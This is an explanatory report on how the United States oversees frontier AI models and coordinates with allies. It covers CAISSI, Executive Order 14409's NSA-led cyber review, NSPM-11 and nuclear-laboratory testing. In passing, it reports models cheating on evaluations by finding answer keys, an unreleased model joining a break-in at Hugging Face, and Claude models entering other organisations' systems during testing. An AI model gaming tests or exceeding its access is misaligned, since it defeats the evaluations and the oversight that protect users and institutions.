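# How the United States coordinates with other governments on frontier AI risks, and the part played by national security agencies

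## Who oversees frontier AI, and why governments need one another

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Earlier AI systems mostly did one job each, but a general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and translate contracts. A few companies build nearly all frontier models, and people in almost every country use them. Most of these companies are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

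Governments worry about frontier models because their useful abilities are hard to separate from their dangerous ones. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a hospital's software can also find that flaw for an attacker. Developers also don't know in advance exactly what a model will be able to do. They train it on enormous amounts of text and code, then test it to find out.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. To test whether a model can break into computers, for example, testers build a small network, seal it off from the internet, give the model the tools a human hacker would have, and set a goal they can check, such as reading a file the model has no permission to open. They run the task many times and compare the number of successes with the scores of earlier models or human experts. To test safeguards, they spend hours or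 weeks trying to get the model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse.

Testing a model's capabilities requires a different version of the model than testing its safeguards. If a model refuses to attempt a hacking task, it scores zero, and testers don't learn whether it could have succeeded. Developers therefore often give the US government models with safeguards reduced or removed, as described in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Capability and safeguard tests are usually called pre-release testing when a government or outside body runs them before the model is released to customers or the public.

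### Who does what in Washington

No federal agency licenses AI models, so a company may train and sell one without permission. The closest thing to licensing is a voluntary security review under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing. Several agencies each handle part of AI oversight.

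The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of NIST inside the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

Security agencies handle most of the work on cyber risk. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence and code-making agency, does the classified work, and one of its top officials wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and helps hospitals, banks and utilities defend theirs. Its binding directives apply to federal agencies, not AI developers. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy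 from inside the White House.

The Energy Department holds the nuclear expertise. Three of its national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model's answer about warhead design is dangerously correct, an evaluator has to know how warheads work, and US law keeps that knowledge secret. The department also promotes AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Secretary is to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-driven research.

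Export control is the part of this system with legal force, because a company that needs an export licence cannot lawfully ship without one. The Commerce Department has, for example, authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which developers use to train and run large models. The department contains both the bureau that issues these licences and the centre that tests models by consent, and companies are presumably aware of this when they decide whether to volunteer their models.

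In October 2026 President Trump added a coordinating body on top, the Super Intelligence Force. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that it answers directly to the President and the White House chief of staff, and that its four leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Two of the four come from intelligence and defence, but none comes from the Commerce Department, which is responsible for both CAISSI and the export controls.

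### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

CAISSI has had three names in three years. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order on AI safety that President Biden had signed in October. When it announced the institute, the Commerce Department (2023) promised that the new body would work with similar ones in allied and partner nations, first among them Britain's, "to align and coordinate work in this sphere". In a speech that month, an official quoted by NIST (2023) went further, calling the goal "global AI policy alignment". The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024.

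Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. A replacement order in the Federal Register (2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The institute created by Biden's order survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had been used for too long as a cover for censorship and regulation. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick promised in the same statement both to free innovators from standards and to hold them to national security standards.

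In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from an approach that had put speed ahead of guardrails. That fairly describes the White House's tone, but there was more continuity at the centre itself, which kept testing models and expanded from two companies to five.

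The third name came out of an order Trump issued on 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House said the old name wrongly implied that the tools merely copy human thinking, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. SI keeps the US Code's existing definition of AI, although the order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term.

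This can confuse readers who know the older sense of "superintelligence", which researchers use for AI far beyond human ability. The official American term applies to every system the statute covers, however modest. Agencies complied quickly. By the following afternoon, NIST had given a nine-year-old topic page its new title, *Super intelligence* (2017), and CAISI had become CAISSI.

The mandate hardly changed with the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's own page, lists six duties:

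1. Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of SI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
2. Sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. The focus is on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
3. Assess what American and adversary systems can do, who is adopting foreign systems, and how the international competition stands.
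4. Look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control or misuse a system).
5. Work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on methods and on the evaluations themselves.
6. Represent US interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure US dominance of international standards.

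These six duties, none of which includes the word "safety", are the ones Lutnick issued in June 2025, except that they use "SI" in place of "AI" and omit a reference to one NIST laboratory.

Two of CAISI's duties matter a good deal for relations with other governments. The second limits its leading role to unclassified evaluations and does not include nuclear weapons among its examples. The limit is not absolute, since the May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings and experts from across government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. But a foreign institute that deals only with CAISI is dealing with the unclassified part of the American effort. The sixth duty also makes CAISI an awkward partner, because its staff are supposed to exchange findings with foreign testers while resisting regulations that those testers' governments may write.

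### The foreign counterparts

Other governments have built bodies that resemble CAISSI in some respects, and a few have built regulators, which the United States has not.

- The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the science and technology ministry, with more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, which it tests by voluntary agreement.
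- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, a binding law backed by fines.
- The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government launched in 2024, funds and conducts research, and confusingly shares the abbreviation CAISI with the former American body.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute, housed in the government's information technology agency, publishes guidance on how to evaluate models and has no power to compel anyone.
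- South Korea's institute, part of a state electronics laboratory, does research and testing, while the country's science ministry enforces its AI law.
- Singapore's institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, works on testing methods and safeguards.
- China divides the work between the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can demand a security assessment and registration before a chatbot opens to the public, and a newer association of research institutes that speaks for China at international meetings.

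Legal power over developers therefore lies with the European Union, South Korea's science ministry and the Chinese government. The technical institutes of Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore rely on developers' voluntary cooperation, as CAISI does. The United States has most of the frontier developers but no licensing authority over their models, while the governments that do have authority over AI products mostly have to exercise it on companies based in other countries.

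### Four things governments can coordinate

"Coordination on AI risk" can mean at least four different things, and two governments may manage one of them while failing at the rest.

Governments can coordinate access to models. For instance, CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK might both receive the same unreleased model from a developer in the same week, with its safeguards turned off. The governments cannot arrange this on their own, because the developer has to agree to hand over its most valuable property, and each extra recipient is another place it could be stolen from.

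They can coordinate test methods. Suppose two institutes give a model the same hacking task, which it solves on one attempt in five. The first institute allows a single attempt and reports a success rate of 20%. The second allows ten and counts the model as successful if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The two reports seem to describe different models, and a minister who reads both may conclude that one institute made a mistake. Agreeing on the number of attempts would remove this discrepancy. A shared way of catching models that cheat, for example by finding the answer key, would also make results easier to compare. CAISI's research blog discusses this kind of cheating. Methods are the easiest of the four to share because the institutes can publish them, except where the test questions would help an attacker.

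Governments can also warn one another about dangers. If an American agency learns during testing that a model can break a type of software used by British hospitals, it can tell the British government before the model's release so that the hospitals can install a fix. Speed and discretion matter far more for sharing warnings than for sharing methods. A warning may reveal how the sender learned of the danger, and criminals could use a leaked warning to plan an attack.

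Governments can also coordinate rules. A country that requires a test report before a model goes on sale might accept one already prepared in another country, an arrangement known as mutual recognition. This requires someone with legal authority on each side and a report that one government is willing to show the other, and the American system is weak on both counts.

### Why governments coordinate, and why they hold back

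The simplest reason for governments to coordinate is that models cross borders. A developer in San Francisco can offer a new model to customers in Tokyo on the day of its release, and a Japanese agency that wants to know the risks beforehand needs help from the company or from Washington. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the complete system for anyone to download, are even harder to control because no government can recall the copies. AISI found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A dangerous skill that appears first in a closed American model may therefore be available everywhere, without enforceable safeguards, about half a year later, so governments need to warn one another before then.

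A second reason to cooperate is to avoid duplicating work. CAISSI carried out its own assessment of GLM-5.2, so two friendly governments spent staff time and computing power on the same model within months of each other. Some repetition is useful, because two teams that reach the same result independently are more convincing than one. But repeating everything would be hard to justify when so few people can do the work. AISI recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and every institute competes for that same small group. Some of the expertise is also secret. Most countries have no nuclear weapons designers and could not run a serious nuclear evaluation however much they spent.

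The pursuit of commercial advantage works against cooperation. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration's policy website, states, "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards." It also describes a programme to export American chips, models and standards together. An administration with this view will welcome allies adopting American test methods, but it has much less reason to accept theirs, or to give a foreign regulator findings that might justify keeping an American product off the market.

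Secrecy also makes coordination harder, though security agencies have sound reasons for it. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could show others how to do the same. It may also reveal weaknesses in that system that the NSA knows about and wants to keep using. But the secrecy extends beyond test results. Washington settled its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not released it. Allies cannot align their procedures with the framework unless someone shows it to them privately.

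Distrust also hinders coordination, most openly between the United States and China. CAISI has orders to search adversaries' systems for hidden backdoors, and Chinese officials have good reason to read an American safety finding about a Chinese model as an attack on a competitor. Distrust among allies is less open, but a European official who tells CAISI about a weakness in an American model is giving that information to an office whose duties include arguing against European regulation.

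## The US security review of new models under Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of how well it could break into computer systems. The company assessed the danger and decided on the limits itself. The White House had no procedure for checking that assessment, or for responding if another developer built a similar model and chose to sell it.

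By early May, officials were weighing an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting every new model before it went on sale, and had already briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see models before release but have no power to block them. A draft from later that month allowed up to 90 days of review. The website Tech Jacks Solutions described that review as mandatory, which is hard to confirm, and reported that the White House pulled the draft on 21 May. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days for review and lets developers choose whether to take part.

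### How Section 3 works

Much of Executive Order 14409 deals with ordinary cyber defence. Trump put the Treasury, for example, in charge of a clearinghouse where companies and agencies pool the software flaws they find and decide which to patch first. Section 3, which covers new models, gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review.

The review starts with a classified benchmark, a set of scored tasks that measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the benchmark and choose a threshold on it, which is also classified. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term any other way, so outsiders know only that it concerns hacking. The Treasury seems an odd choice for this work, although banks have a lot to lose from a model that can break into their systems. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing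 what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the department is fairly new to AI.

The NSA director then makes the decision, under a loosely drafted sentence: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA." Grammatically, "determination" refers to the choice of threshold, not the verdict on a particular model, but Defense One (2026) and other commentators take the director to decide which models are covered as well. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Pentagon. NIST, CAISI's parent body, helps design the process but is not among those the director must consult on this decision.

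A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", organisations chosen to receive it early. Suppose a company wants banks and power companies to start using its model on 1 October to look for weaknesses in their own security. The government could have the model from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that general release usually comes after the partner phase, so ordinary customers can wait much longer than 30 days.

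The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, and the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Its stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure.

Section 3 ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to Section 3, so officials can still use other laws, as they did that same month with export controls on Anthropic's models. They can also ask companies to restrict a release voluntarily. On 26 June, five weeks before the framework was due, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity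 model. No statute required OpenAI to agree, but a company that sells to the government and fears worse rules has good reason to.

The order doesn't mention allied governments. It has no provision for allies to help build the benchmark, see a result or propose a trusted partner, though it doesn't forbid this either. Its only sentence about sharing assessments mentions "AI developers and researchers". The term "trusted partner" could probably cover the operator of Britain's electricity grid, since the order doesn't require the infrastructure to be American. But officials don't have to read it that way, and allies have no procedure for asking them to.

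### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and quoted an official who said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. The next day White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings.

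Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either phrase. This definition is vaguer than the order's and possibly broader, because a "national security risk" could include help with biological weapons as well as hacking. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part. They want models that are nearly ready for release, which lets them test roughly what customers will get but leaves the developer little time to make changes.

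The framework also limits employees' access to the model during those 30 days. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) took this to mean the developer's own employees. If that is right, a company could be unable to use its best model for a month, and the government would gain some control over internal use, which earlier proposals mostly ignored. Internal use matters because an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But the order also requires protection against "insider risk", so the limit may apply to government employees instead.

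Open-weight models are exempt. Officials told industry that they might add them later, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), but for now the framework disclaims any restriction on open models after release. A voluntary scheme would have little influence over Chinese developers anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The administration has considered trade restrictions for those models and an NSA advisory discouraging their use. But the exemption also covers American open models. The best open models are only months behind closed ones, so a dangerous ability that the NSA studies in a closed model could soon appear in an open model that was never reviewed.

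People briefed on the framework defended keeping it private on national security grounds and because the document will keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, answered the national security argument well when he told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". A leaked test question could help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass, but publishing the definition of "trusted partner" would do neither. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom of information request for the text. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right also wanted it published, and that the White House had left most open-source developers out of the preview.

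The secrecy also leaves it unclear how the framework treats allied governments. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed as unknown whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. By then Washington and London had already had a dispute over a request to withhold models from AISI.

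### Which companies take part

DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say in August which companies had joined. The best evidence of who joined comes from press coverage of who attended the August meeting, an accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September, and the voluntary testing agreements with CAISI, which are separate from the order and older than it.

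| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | Named as attending in August | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Since 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Since May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | Yes | No |
| xAI | Since May 2026 | No | Yes |
| Meta | White House urged it in June 2026 to submit models | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | None reported | Yes | Yes |

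Nolan reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but agreeing to a voluntary framework doesn't commit a company to submitting any particular model. Meta held out longest among the large developers. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House was still publicly urging Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others, which were already submitting models. Companies with less advanced systems will probably stay outside the framework, so it may cover today's leaders fairly well but cover companies that later catch up with them poorly.

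The September accord covers different ground. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it, each company should set up four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep the model from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
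2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking was clearly a response to earlier incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord is broader than the order in that it applies throughout a model's life and covers more than cyber risk, but none of its four layers involves a government. The auditor reports to the company's board, so the NSA and foreign testing institutes learn its findings only if the company chooses to tell them.

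The accord is also unenforceable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it only "a start". The text says, though, that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### NSPM-11 and the dispute with Anthropic

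The same agencies that review new models also buy them. Three days after signing the order, Trump set the terms for these purchases in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden memorandum on AI in national security. It directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and to buy from several vendors. It also forbids them to depend on any AI system that a company could switch off, degrade or materially change without the government's knowledge and approval. To the extent the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing.

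NSPM-11 also gives the NSA a larger role in testing. The agency is to form partnerships with willing companies through its AI Security Center. These may involve sharing threat intelligence, staging joint mock attacks on models, helping to vet employees and protecting data centres. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, which they are to publish only "where appropriate".

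The order mentions allies in only one passage. The Director of National Intelligence is to collect intelligence on foreign AI technologies and on foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness, and the Secretary of State is to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. This would help allies learn what Chinese models can do, but it doesn't cover American models. The wording is also broad enough to let US agencies collect intelligence on an allied country's AI law if officials decide that the law threatens US competitiveness.

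Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz disagree in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* about how far the memo breaks with the past. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees a real break, because Biden sent frontier testing through NIST and sought shared international norms, while the new approach brings testing in-house. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change, and worries mainly about whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out the memo's promises of accountability. Nguyen's contrast needs some qualification because CAISI went on testing models for the government, though the new powers have gone to the security agencies.

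The ban on vendors' off-switches grew out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose contract barred the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use them for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. The government holds that soldiers can't rely on a system that a supplier might restrict mid-mission, and that elected officials should decide what the military does within the law. Anthropic holds that a supplier may set limits on its product, and that the government used a security label to punish it for speaking up for those limits.

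The courts have split so far. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

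This matters for the review because the NSA, whose director decides whether Anthropic's models are covered, is part of the Pentagon, which is fighting Anthropic in court over a contract. Although the director may well judge the models on their merits, an ally that received an NSA warning about an Anthropic model couldn't examine the evidence to see how much the dispute had influenced it.

### Should a signals intelligence agency be in charge?

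The argument for involving the NSA starts with its access to secret information. A public test can show whether a model can carry out attacks that researchers have already described. To judge how much that matters, a tester also needs to know which flaws foreign spies are exploiting now, how well the best human attackers perform, and which American systems would be breached first, and much of this is secret. Secret tasks also make better tests, because a model can't have learned the answers from the internet during training.

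The agency also has secure buildings, isolated networks and staff with clearances. Any foreign intelligence service would want a covered model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and developers will hesitate to give them to an office that can't protect them. However, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, warns that storing sensitive model details and threat data together in federal systems could attract attackers.

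These are good reasons for the NSA to write and host the test, but they don't show that it should also decide which models are covered. CAISI can already take part in classified testing, and a civilian office with cleared staff could make the decision using the NSA's results.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services for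 federal use after an outside assessment.

This would be an improvement, but the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a centre that told the NSA its threshold was badly chosen would be criticising part of its own sponsor. The federation's other proposal seems easier to defend. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A foreign hospital network could then at least see whether it might qualify.

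Some members of Congress want more government oversight. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under civilian leadership. She told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute wants less oversight and calls the present arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", but like Trahan he objects to rules that outsiders can't read.

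The review could miss dangerous models no matter who runs it. The Congressional Research Service gives three possible reasons: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. It also notes that the order provides no new funding. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Service suggests that Congress could keep the voluntary approach or consider requiring tests of certain models before release.

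The most immediate of these problems is that the order's benchmark measures only cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall below the threshold. Unless the August framework widened the definition without public notice, nothing in the order would bring such a model to the NSA director's attention. CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories still handle biological, chemical and nuclear risks, in which the NSA, as a signals intelligence agency, has no special expertise.

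The threshold will also become outdated quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted Stanford's annual AI Index, which warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Once most new models complete nearly every task on a benchmark, it can't be used to distinguish alarming models from ordinary ones. If the NSA keeps the current threshold, it will soon have to review almost every new model. If it raises the threshold, models as capable as the ones that prompted the order will be released without review. Either choice could be reasonable, but few people will know which one the agency has made because the threshold is classified.

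### Why a secret threshold is hard to share

If a foreign regulator asks the US government whether a new American model is dangerous, the simplest reply would be whether the model is covered, with no scores or test questions. Even that would reveal something about the threshold for coverage. Suppose models scoring 40 and 55 on a public hacking test turn out not to be covered, while models scoring 62 and 70 are. Anyone comparing these results could guess that the threshold corresponds to a public score of roughly 55 to 62, and a few more answers would narrow the range. The public test won't match the classified one exactly, but an official responsible for protecting the threshold still has a sound reason to refuse to say whether a model is covered.

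The answer would also be hard to use. A model may not be covered because it scored below the threshold, because it is open-weight, or because its developer never submitted it. The last two reasons are not evidence that the model is safe. A model that scored below the threshold could still be dangerous in other ways, since the threshold concerns only hacking.

Foreign regulators would find a "covered" designation no easier to act on. A regulator that restricts a product normally has to give the company reasons and defend them if the company goes to court, and it can't defend a decision based on a classified American test that it has never seen. The same secrecy hinders mutual recognition from the start, because a regulator can't judge whether a foreign test is as strict as its own without knowing what is in it. The Congressional Research Service compares covered models to the lasers and sensors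 that fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some forty governments coordinate their export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. But Wassenaar relies on a public list with technical limits, and there is no public equivalent for the NSA's threshold.

Until recently, foreign governments could look to CAISI's published findings instead. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings from testing frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If those reports were right, allies were losing their public source of American test results just as the NSA was building a non-public one.

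That leaves allied intelligence agencies, which have cleared staff and secure networks and already exchange secrets with the NSA. They can receive a classified warning and use it to protect their own governments' systems. But they don't decide which AI products may go on sale, and they usually can't show the warning to the regulators who do.

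## The nuclear weapons laboratories and their foreign partners

The NSA's benchmark covers only hacking. Assessing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon is the job of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads and oversees the three weapons laboratories. Tests for this ability are even harder to share than the NSA's, because US law automatically makes most of their content secret. But the laboratories have shared nuclear secrets with Britain for more than sixty years, and they have some experience working with rivals.

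### Why the test questions are secret

In the United States, nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Most other government secrets begin as ordinary information that an official decides to classify. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that Congress kept the strict controls of the wartime Manhattan Project in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and named the protected information "Restricted Data". Under the current Act, of 1954, this includes data on how to design, make and use atomic weapons.

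*AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, describes two cases from the 1970s that bear on AI. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. In 1979 the Energy Department sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on interviews and public material, but the government argued that the danger came from putting the pieces together. A judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case months later, after other people had published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

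Language models are good at combining information, and Zhang and Henderson think a court would quite probably treat a model's bomb instructions as Restricted Data even if every piece of information in them was public. They also suggest that the weights of an open model could be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they are created, because nobody can reliably filter the model's output after release. These are broad conclusions to draw from one preliminary injunction, but a developer's lawyers can't ignore them.

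The practical problem for testers is marking the model's answers. Suppose a company asks its model how to shape a particular part of a warhead. The company's staff can't tell whether the reply is right. A physicist at Los Alamos could, but isn't allowed to tell anyone without clearance, because confirming a correct reply would reveal a secret. The questions are sensitive too, because a good question reveals which details a bomb designer has to get right. A serious test therefore needs weapons designers, cleared staff and classified computers, which in the United States are found together at the weapons laboratories.

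Biology is different, because much of the relevant knowledge is in published journals and a company can write and mark its own tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for its September models, for example, Anthropic publicly judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The document has no nuclear chapter. UK AISI has tested more than 30 models and describes test suites for cyber, chemical and biological risks and for alignment, but likewise mentions no nuclear suite.

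### What the laboratories do now

In April 2024, NNSA staff started testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, trying to get them to give away sensitive nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the tests public in November. Anthropic said it would share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

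Six days after that report, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. According to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), its first members were the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests and assess risks together in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber attacks and conventional weapons.

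The institute chairs the task force, TRAINS, although it has no nuclear expertise itself. This arrangement is sensible because the institute has agreements with developers and can obtain unreleased models, while the laboratories can recognize a dangerous answer. TRAINS survived the change of administration.

The laboratories' equipment has lagged behind their duties. In October 2024 President Biden told the NNSA to seek to develop, within 120 days, a capability for rapid and systematic nuclear testing of AI models. It was to include automated tests, computers that could handle Restricted Data and an interface for human testers. The deadline fell in February 2025. Ten months later the NNSA began a project to improve its systems, partly because limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats", according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing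 National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The project's $28.4 million must also pay for tracking wildfires near nuclear sites and modernising a tool that assesses radiological accidents. The public text of NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's instructions, contains no order to build the testing capability, though its classified annex may.

The laboratories have at least one suitable place to run a test. In August 2025 Los Alamos put OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that researchers from all the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) laboratories share. The agency's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) presents this as a way to speed up national security research and doesn't describe it as a safety test. But cleared staff can put classified questions to a model running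 on a classified network, which is otherwise one of the hardest things to arrange.

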